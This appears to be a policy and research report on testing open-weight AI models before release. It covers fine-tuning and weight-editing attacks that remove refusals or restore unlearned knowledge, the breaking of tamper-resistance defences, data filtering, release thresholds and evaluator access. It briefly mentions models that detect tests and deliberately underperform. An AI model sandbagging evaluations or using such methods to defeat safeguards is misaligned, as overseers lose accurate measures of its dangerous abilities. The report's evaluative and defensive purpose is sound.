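Representation rerouting did best on the researchers' combined measure of forgetting the target knowledge and keeping everything else, and it looked almost perfect when tested with prompts. A reviewer who used only prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering better, but it left the model less able to write fluent text.

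Fine-tuning also matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the 65. A short fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what people will later elicit with clever prompts, so it is useful for closed models too.

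This result shows that tampering with little compute predicts how well prompting attacks work, but a reviewer of open weights needs to know whether it also predicts the effects of tampering with much more compute. Che and colleagues compare their approach to engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times greater than those it will carry. An engineer can test a beam beyond its expected load, but a reviewer with a month can't train a model harder than a well-funded laboratory will over the following year. All 65 models also came from one small model, and other models may behave differently.

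### The gap that refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its refusals. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, which needs no training.

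Researchers estimated danger by multiplying a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions by the share of openly dangerous requests it answered. A model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.04 if it answered 5% of such requests (0.85 × 0.05) and about 0.81 if it answered 95%.

The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while copies with their refusals removed answered up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, whether or not refusals had been removed. The danger score therefore stayed low for most original models at every size but kept growing with size for the modified copies, so testing only the original becomes more misleading as models improve.

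The score is a rough proxy because it combines dangerous requests with harmless quiz questions, and a model might know the quiz answers but give poor advice on a real weapon. Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 points worse, although direct editing did little damage.

Reviewers can confidently predict that a copy with its refusals removed will know roughly what the original knew. Predicting what new abilities a modified copy will learn is much harder.

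### Safeguards that were meant to last

Reviewers would have less to predict if developers could build safeguards that survived tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of such safeguards in recent years, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of attacks and measurements for comparing them. One of the best known is TAR, the method that held out in the table above. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) presented it as the first to withstand its developers' demanding tests, and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and most of 28 simulated adversaries.

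Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those tests using the original team's code and model. They ran three of the team's attacks five times each with different random seeds, which alter details such as the order of the training examples. The model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio before the attacks. The best run of each attack brought it above 60%, close to its score before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the original team had reported its results accurately but drawn a strong conclusion from too few runs.

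Nobody limits how often people retrain a model on their own machines, so an attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest. If an attack succeeds one time in five, someone who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

Qi and colleagues found other problems using tests that a reviewer could easily repeat. An early version of the TAR model scored above 45% when they just changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. Training a later version on material it was not meant to forget also largely restored the knowledge it was meant to lose, which suggests that TAR had hidden that knowledge without removing it. The original paper's main table averaged the results over the 28 adversaries, which is the wrong summary because an attacker needs only one method that works. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were variations on a single attack, and the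 paper's own results included one that largely broke the defence.

The same researchers also broke RepNoise, a second defence, by similar means. They recommend that developers make narrower claims, as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It proposes a defence for models in which a small part stays protected while users train the rest. It claims resistance only to low-budget fine-tuning, not to attackers who bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. The claim is clear enough for a reviewer to check, but a determined attacker would probably use one of the excluded methods.

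Newer defences have done little better. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six of them on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for longer than usual. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable in general, which would make it less useful to an attacker. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that even a defence that survived training would be incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

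Nvidia expects outside scrutiny to improve safeguards over time. So far, scrutiny has exposed weaknesses in safeguards faster than it has improved them. Qi and colleagues, for example, could test TAR because its developers had published the model and the code. For now, a reviewer has little reason to count any safeguard added after training as lasting protection.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The filter first searched every document for suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of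 the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing kind of material for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still contrasted this result with unlearning methods that fail after several hundred steps.

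Although 10,000 steps is comparatively many, the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little extra money. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and related documents cost over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise. Filtering therefore protects much better against people who have computing power but no specialist knowledge than against an expert team.

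Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the knowledge directly. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, as a web search might. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, made this attack harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. The researchers describe their attacks as a lower bound on what others could achieve. Their models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

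Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. They also report that the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, although developers disclose too little about their filters to compare them properly. It remains unclear whether filtering can limit hacking ability, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

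Reviewers are better placed to predict what modified copies will do in biology than in cyberattacks. If a developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data well and showed that the model still lacked that knowledge after serious attempts to add it through further training, a reviewer could be fairly confident about how much the model would help amateurs. No comparable evidence exists yet for hacking. The filtering also has to happen before training, so a reviewer who first sees the finished model can only check whether it worked.

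### What developers have tested

Many developers publish weights without the tests that these experiments suggest are needed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They note that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones, and they propose four "proportional evaluation" practices. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

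The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, since some may be too weak to cause serious harm however people modify them. But for most of these models, nobody seems to have a good estimate from before release to compare with what modified copies later did, so it is hard to learn from experience how well such estimates work.

Durable safeguards are rare too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found none on the published weights of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1.

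A small group of people produced much of this research. Stephen Casper of MIT is an author of the tampering study, the filtering study, the RAND review and the survey of open technical problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent works would be. Zloczower and colleagues, who wrote none of the four, also found that safeguards failed when models were modified.

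### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The experiments above mostly used small models and small budgets. Z.ai's two releases of 2026 show what a well-equipped developer can get out of a large model by training it further. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. A base model is what a developer has after the long first phase of training on general text. "Every gain comes from post-training", the phases that follow. The card gives these results for hacking:

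| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks, average score | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved of 869, with 2 hours for each | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved of 869, with 6 hours for each | 39 | 130 |
| CyberGym: finding vulnerabilities, % | 77.2 | 84.5 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 improved on it only modestly, but the ability to exploit flaws more than doubled. The low starting point for exploitation is credible because it is close to CAISI's own figure of 21.4 for GLM-5.2. If the two sets of scores are comparable, further training of the same base raised the exploitation score from well under half of Claude Mythos Preview's 57.2 to nearly the same level. Part of the gain may come from the testing set-up, which the card describes for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2.

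The implications for a review of GLM-5.2 have to be inferred. Reviewers who tested the model as published would have scored it in the low twenties, which would have been accurate for that version. Removing its refusals would probably have added very little, because CAISI saw no refusals on the exploit tasks it checked, and the model refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Only substantial further training could have revealed the additional 30 points.

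A month-long tampering test would probably have missed most of them. OpenAI has some of the best training methods in the industry, but when it trained gpt-oss for hacking, the model gained almost nothing. Z.ai reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Z.ai was surprised even with its own data and engineers, so an outside panel would most likely have been surprised too.

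The failure to predict GLM-5.3 from tests of GLM-5.2 would matter most if someone other than Z.ai had made the same improvement and published or used the result without any review. Z.ai is a major AI developer, and few attackers have the hardware and skill to retrain a model with 753 billion weights. The model card doesn't disclose what the retraining cost. If it cost tens of millions of dollars, reviewers of GLM-5.2 could reasonably have ignored the possibility that a criminal group would do the same, but not that a government or a rival company would. Reviewers could also have tested GLM-5.3 separately, because it was a new release.

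The case is strong evidence that testing published weights can greatly underestimate what modified copies will do. It is weaker evidence about ordinary attackers. A reviewer could add a safety margin to the measured score, but one pair of models isn't enough to determine how large the margin should be.

### More time, better tools and models that notice tests

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. In the ExploitGym results, GLM-5.2 solved about a third more tasks with six hours per task instead of two, and GLM-5.3 solved about a quarter more. A reviewer's results therefore depend partly on the time limit. As computing gets cheaper, attackers will be able to run the same model for longer than the reviewers could afford.

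New tools can also weaken a safeguard after release. The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments improved as soon as they had the right text to read, so a better search tool could weaken the protection years later. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if an AI assistant can do the engineering needed to get around a safeguard, the safeguard mostly just adds to the attacker's costs. An assumption that attackers can't fine-tune a model well may no longer hold a year after the review.

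Some models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability. Testers who have the weights can partly counter this with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought out abilities that a model had but wasn't showing. This can reveal an ability whatever caused the model to hide it, but only if testers know which ability to look for and have suitable examples to train on. It would be less reliable for long, open-ended tasks, where testers may be unable to tell whether a model is underperforming or can't do the work.

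### What would settle the dispute

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. Researchers could investigate this by recording predictions and checking them later. Before a release, reviewers would modify the model within a fixed time and budget. They would then register the highest score they expected any copy made by attackers with a stated level of resources to reach on a named set of tests within a year. A year later, another team would test the strongest public copies with the best tools then available. Because the most dangerous copies may never become public, the team would also modify the model itself to try to exceed the predicted score.

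If the predictions held for nearly all of a few dozen releases, including some models that improved a great deal after modification, it would be hard to keep arguing that pre-release tests reveal too little to justify a delay. If modified copies regularly exceeded the predictions, reviewers would have to treat a good result as evidence only about the model as tested. Supporters of immediate publication and of binding approval would still disagree about what to do with models whose future nobody can predict, but the dispute would be about how much risk to accept rather than what tests can show.

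A first attempt could start now, because the weights of GLM-5.2 are public and the scores of its successor, GLM-5.3, are known. An independent team could spend a month and a realistic budget training GLM-5.2 to exploit software flaws, without help from GLM-5.3. If the trained model reached 50 on ExploitBench, a pre-release review could have found most of the later improvement. If it reached only 30, either the test was too weak or the improvement was beyond most attackers. Z.ai could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing how much computing power and specialist data its own training required.

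## What a model must show before its weights are published

Even after reviewers have modified a model and fairly estimated the worst that others could make it do, someone must decide whether that worst is acceptable. Developers have no shared rule for deciding this. As the Centre for Future Generations points out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The possible rules differ mainly in whether they compare the model with a fixed level of danger, the models people already have, or the state of the defences.

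### A fixed limit

The simplest rule sets a level of dangerous ability that no published model may reach. OpenAI's "High" level for biology could be that level.

Toh and Jain propose a broader version with three tiers. They would allow open weights for teaching models and some research models, but never for systems at or near the frontier. They would assess a system's capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates. An agent that runs for long periods with authority over outside systems would therefore move towards the closed tier even if its test scores were moderate.

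A fixed limit doesn't rise when competitors release stronger models, but it can block a model even when anyone can already download one that is just as dangerous. What counts as "near the frontier" also changes, since last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Regulators would therefore have to define the top tier by particular abilities. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to count most in that tier.

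### Marginal risk and its baseline

A marginal rule asks how much a release would add to the risk that already exists. It avoids blocking harmless duplicates, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. In this invented example, a new open model scores 55 on a test of hacking ability after testers have removed its refusals and trained it further:

| Baseline | Baseline score | What the new model adds |
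|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model, modified in the same way | 40 | 15 |
| Best hosted model, safeguards switched off | 60 | Nothing |
| The same hosted model, as far as misusers can get past its safeguards | 45 | 10 |

The best score an attacker can get today is 45, so the new model adds 10 points. The hosted model's score of 60 is the wrong baseline because the public never gets that version. The real increase is probably larger than 10 points, since a host may catch the attacker or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

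A realistic baseline based on hosted models is hard to measure. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 review of open models by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found it unclear how the risk of people jailbreaking future closed models for weapons information would compare with the risk of them augmenting open ones. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline.

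Developers have chosen different baselines. The outside testers of Thinking Machines' Inkling compared its dangerous abilities with those of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open models to see what it would add to the abilities already available, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3 to check whether it stayed under a fixed limit.

The baseline also depends on which countries' models it includes. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Meta's Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Without it and another new American model, Lambert wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open therefore advanced American open models much more than it advanced open models worldwide, if it advanced those at all. Lambert was comparing general ability,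 but the same problem arises with dangerous abilities. The worldwide baseline is the right one for estimating what attackers gain, because they can download models from any country.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over the best model already public. Ten developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 5%. Every release passes, because each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, but the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After 15 such releases, it has more than doubled.

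Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss as "based on a moving target". DeepSeek's policy has a similar weakness, because each stronger open release raises the level at which its ethics committee must approve a model.

A developer can reply that its own release adds little risk, so withholding it would change little. That is true if its competitors will publish whatever they like. If the sixth developer in the example holds back and the seventh publishes a month later, the risk reaches the same level with a month's delay.

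The reply fails if everyone follows the rule. Without the sixth release, the seventh model would be 10.25% above the baseline (1.05² = 1.1025), and the regulator would refuse it. So the sixth release adds only 5% itself, but it also makes the seventh permissible. It may also help competitors technically, since they can build on its weights or train their own models on its answers.

Harm may not grow in proportion to ability. Tse and colleagues describe "bottleneck capabilities", without which an attack fails. If a model can help with every step of an attack but one, a small improvement that supplies the missing step could matter more than all the earlier improvements. Tests can easily miss a 5% improvement, because it is often smaller than their margin of error.

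A regulator could instead limit the total increase in risk. If releases may raise the risk by at most 20% over its level on a fixed date, the first three in the example pass (1.05³ ≈ 1.16) and the fourth fails (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). This is hard on the fourth developer, whose model adds no more risk than each earlier one did. The limit also would not stop foreign developers who ignore it. If they raise the worldwide risk, the regulator may have to move the baseline, but it would do so openly and give reasons. Tse and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which developers periodically check whether they should change the threshold because of the overall trend.

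A sensible rule would combine a fixed limit with an exception based on marginal risk. A developer could publish a model above the limit if it showed that attackers could already download something equally useful. A model slightly more useful to attackers than the existing one would not qualify, so the exception would not let risk rise through a series of small steps.

### A lower limit for open weights

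Tse and colleagues argue that an ability may be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in an open one, because more people can misuse it and nobody monitors how they use it. They don't quantify the difference in risk, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a hosted model, and each attempt that gets past the host has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If the host blocks 95% of attempts, 50 get through and cause 50 × 0.02 = 1 serious harm a year on average. With a downloaded model, all 1,000 get through. To keep the average at 1, the risk per attempt would have to be 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%, one twentieth of the risk acceptable for the hosted model.

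The factor of 20 assumes, among other things, that the host blocks 95% of attempts. If the host blocks only half, the factor falls to 2. If attackers prefer open models and make twice as many attempts with them, it rises to 40. It also falls if blocked attackers can switch to another open model that is nearly as good.

Hosting a model gives less protection against persistent attackers. Suppose each attacker tries 20 times, with the same 5% chance of getting through each time. About 64% will succeed at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), so hosting prevents only about a third of attacks, and the limit for open models need be only about 1.6 times lower than the limit for hosted ones. A host that bans people after a few suspicious requests stops many more attackers. To set the limit, a regulator would need to know what share of attackers hosts stop, which is harder to measure than the share of requests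 they block.

The calculation also concerns risk rather than test scores. A model that scores half as high as another might carry a twentieth of the risk, or nearly the same risk, depending on which tasks it fails.

A developer can keep the same limit for open and closed models but assume a stronger attacker for open ones, instead of lowering the limit. Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), testers of a hosted model consider people who send clever prompts, while testers of an open model must also consider people who train it further. This accounts for what an attacker can do to the model, but not obviously for the larger number of attackers or the lack of monitoring, so some reduction in the limit still seems justified.

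### Whether defences are ready

The same model is less dangerous where defences are better. Tse and colleagues account for this in their limit, which a model crosses when its abilities, its likely misusers and the conditions of its use together exceed what society can absorb. The developer of a model that is good at hacking could delay publishing the weights until software makers have patched the flaws the model found. For biology, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders, in which suppliers check whether a customer is ordering material for a dangerous organism.

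The developer doesn't control defences such as DNA order screening and software patching, and attackers can look for the weakest ones. If 95% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can try the other 5%. A patch protects only the machines it's installed on, and a retrained model may find new flaws.

Better defences can justify relaxing a limit on a particular ability, but they are a poor reason to publish weights in general. The developer could commit in advance to a measure that outsiders can check, such as publishing once 90% of the exposed machines have the patches for a named set of flaws.

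### Three zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai combines these considerations and sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the refusals or retrain the model maliciously | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Restricts or stages access, for example to vetted researchers, approved uses or hosted access |
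| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a "red line" in an area such as cyberattack or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

To place a model in the green zone, a developer needs evidence about how modified copies behave, as well as evidence that the original refuses harmful requests. A model that the developer hopes to publish can stay in the yellow zone only temporarily, because most of the measures that make its risk tolerable stop working once the public can download the weights. Before the last step of a staged release, the developer should be able to show that the model now belongs in the green zone. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, others have to strengthen their defences.

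Models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, while those well below that level need only a simplified evaluation.

Tse and colleagues recommend placing the limits by "holistic judgment" instead of testing each factor separately. This lets a developer account for unusual circumstances, but two developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI, which did not disclose its thresholds.

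### What Meta's policy requires

Many large developers have written safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as if-then commitments, in which the company applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Meta's policy is especially relevant because the company publishes the weights of some of its strong models and keeps others closed.

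Meta rates a model "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several predefined catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties. A "critical" rating can also restrict further development. Meta counts only outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Because this baseline excludes other AI models, competitors' releases don't raise it, which in principle avoids the ratchet. In practice, Meta has also used marginal comparisons. It cleared its Code World Model by comparing it with models already public, and Axios reported in April that the company wanted to ensure its next open models didn't add new levels of safety risk.

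In its cyber tests, Meta turns a broad limit into a procedure. It first gives the model simple hacking challenges, with up to ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that form of release until harder tests are finished. One example of a high result is breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, in at least one of ten attempts.

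If Meta might publish a model's weights, it also trains the model in the relevant field to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. It did not do this for Code World Model.

The first version, from February 2025, had the instruction "Do not release" for high-risk models. In the April version, Meta replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations", and safeguards must now bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also made the high rating easier to reach, since a model now only has to be a material factor in a catastrophe, not essential to it. Allowing deployment with safeguards makes sense for hosted models, because Meta can maintain the safeguards. For open weights, the safeguards would have to withstand further training, and researchers have found none that does so reliably. If the new rule is read strictly, it should still stop Meta from publishing most high-risk models.

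Meta's approvals also depend on how a model is released. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. Under the framework, Meta must update such a report if it later publishes the model's weights.

Muse Spark Open is an important test of the policy. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, high before safeguards, and the company released it in July after adding several layers of protection. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that Meta promised in August to publish the weights of version 1.2, and also reported plans for an independent board to govern model releases. On 15 October Meta announced the open version in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The company had given the model extra safety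 training and said it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

The announcement doesn't give the model's risk rating before safeguards. If the rating was high, the decision to publish relied on extra training that users may be able to undo. If it was moderate, Meta should explain why this model was less dangerous than version 1.1. Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so it released the weights before the full evidence. It also cited a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April rules may have changed.

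### Release with conditions

A review can end in something between approval and refusal. The usual conditions differ in how much anyone can enforce once people have the file:

| Condition | What still works after a download |
|---|---|
| Release after a fix | The fix, unless users train it away |
| Release after a date | Nothing, since the condition has done its work |
| Release to approved users only | Contracts with those users, until someone leaks a copy |
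| Release of a smaller or filtered model | The missing ability stays missing until someone adds it |
| Release under licence terms | Legal action against users whom the developer can identify |

Publishing a weaker model is the most dependable of these protections, because users never receive the stronger one. Meta did this twice in 2026. It first published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. In October it published Muse Spark but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, partly for security reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Filtering the training data offers similar protection. Tse and colleagues also describe experiments that put selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published file. So far this has worked only at small scale.

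Licences do much less against deliberate misuse. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Licence restrictions also tend to disappear when people modify a model and upload it again. A licence can still influence a company with assets and a reputation to lose, and a hosting platform can cite the licence as a reason to remove a copy.

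Approving individual users works only if every one of them keeps the file secure. A developer could mark each copy in order to trace a leaked one to its recipient. Such marks can survive some modification, but a skilled person can defeat them, and tracing a leak doesn't reverse it. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised processors would, if it worked, give a developer control after the download, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model.

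If a model would be dangerous without its refusals, its developer should rely on conditions that take effect before publication. The developer can add licence terms, but shouldn't count them as a reason to approve the release.

### Fixing the criteria before testing

Once the test results are known, a developer that wants to publish can usually find a reasonable-looking standard that the model meets. Suppose a model is close to the limit and there are five defensible ways to choose the attacker, the baseline and the tests. If the model has a 30% chance of passing under each and the results are independent, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 30%. A reviewer who wants to stop a release can search in the same way for a standard that the model fails.

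Medical researchers and economists register a plan before they run a trial. Zhang proposes registering assumptions about attackers in the same way, describing each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would have shown how much weaker Meta's assumed attacker for Code World Model was than OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

A useful testing plan would name the tests, the baseline and its date, the limit, and the decision that would follow from each possible result. The developer should give the plan to an outside body before testing starts, so that nobody can quietly revise it.

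Developers will still need to make some changes, as OpenAI did when it corrected a faulty biology test. They can explain each change and report the decision each version would have led to.

### When the results are unclear

Tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. Zhang, who quotes the remark, adds that Anthropic had just been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that required proof of safety would therefore block every capable model. It would be more practical to check whether a team with a stated budget and methods tried to push the model past the limit and failed.

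Even that result may be uncertain because the test was small. Suppose the limit is 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a modified model solves 12 out of 40, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the model's true success rate could be above the limit. Reviewers should compare the top of the interval with the limit, since a developer could otherwise benefit from running a small test. They can reduce this uncertainty by running more tasks. If the model solves 48 out of 160 similar tasks, the score is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 23% to 38%, and the model passes.

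Adding test tasks doesn't help if reviewers are unsure whether attackers will be better than the testers. The reviewers need a safety margin instead, so the developer has to accept a lower score as the limit. Tse and colleagues want developers to report the wider uncertainty for open models and take it into account in later decisions.

While a serious doubt remains, the cautious default is to keep the weights private. Meta's provisional high rating has this effect. Toh and Jain would similarly move a model up a tier until its developer supplies the missing evidence of safety. In the meantime, the developer can host the model, if that is safe enough, and run whichever test would settle the doubt. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, there is little reason to wait.

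## How evaluators can get deep access without losing the weights

A limit on what modified copies can do is useful only if someone makes such copies before release. An outside evaluator can't do that through an ordinary chat window. Fine-tuning requires permission to train the model, and some tests require the weights themselves. Each extra permission creates another way for the weights to leak, and weights have leaked before.

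Developers of closed models also resist deep access for commercial reasons. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list what these developers want to hide, including the model's architecture, training methods, data and safeguards. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less to protect, because anyone will be able to work out the architecture from the release. It still has to keep the weights secret until the review ends, and for much longer if the review goes badly.

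### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. Each includes everything in the level above it in this table:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, including to a version without refusals; read the model's reasoning; switch filters off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
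| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on any data; see how likely it was to choose each word | Tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and change the model's internal activity; train it with a custom loss function | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

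AL1 is enough to find obvious dangers. Evaluators can ask for help with a weapon from a version of the model trained not to refuse, and its written reasoning helps them tell inability from reluctance. But they can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts on average, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.995¹⁰⁰). At AL2, evaluators can read the probability of a short answer directly instead of sampling until it appears, and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that prompts miss.

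AL3 lets evaluators look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and change its internal activity to suppress refusals. They can also train the model directly against a particular safeguard by choosing the loss function, the formula that determines what training treats as an error.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

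Those suggestions are too lenient for open weights. Everyone who downloads the model will have at least as much control over it as AL3 provides, so an evaluator at AL1 would be weaker than the attackers it is supposed to anticipate. A tampering test needs at least AL2, and testing the direct edits that Dombrowski and colleagues used to remove refusals needs AL3. The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, supports giving more access. Its minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations include enough technical access to assess the property in question. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that its users can fine-tune, which includes every open-weight model.

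### What evaluators need to hide

Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. A developer that knew the questions in a test of dangerous abilities could train its model to do badly on them. On ordinary benchmarks, developers are tempted to score high instead. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites research showing that one leading lab tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the one that scored best. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

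Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer controls the system and usually knows when an evaluator is using it, so it wouldn't need to detect the test. NIST has begun testing models on "blind" datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

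Privacy conflicts arise when an evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. If the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private, Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem. The owner rarely needs the evaluator's test questions themselves, but it may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure that nobody is stealing the weights, and it will then see the questions.

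Publishing the weights removes them from P_M and leaves P_E unchanged. An evaluator can therefore run secret tests on its own machines after release, as CAISI could with GLM-5.2. Before release, it needs another way to keep its tests secret.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make a test worse. After METR's predecessor, ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead tell evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence. A developer that is about to publish much of that information gives up fairly little by sharing it early.

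### Where to run the tests

Evaluators and developers can choose among five main arrangements, which differ in whose secrets they protect:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Whom one must trust | Main cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
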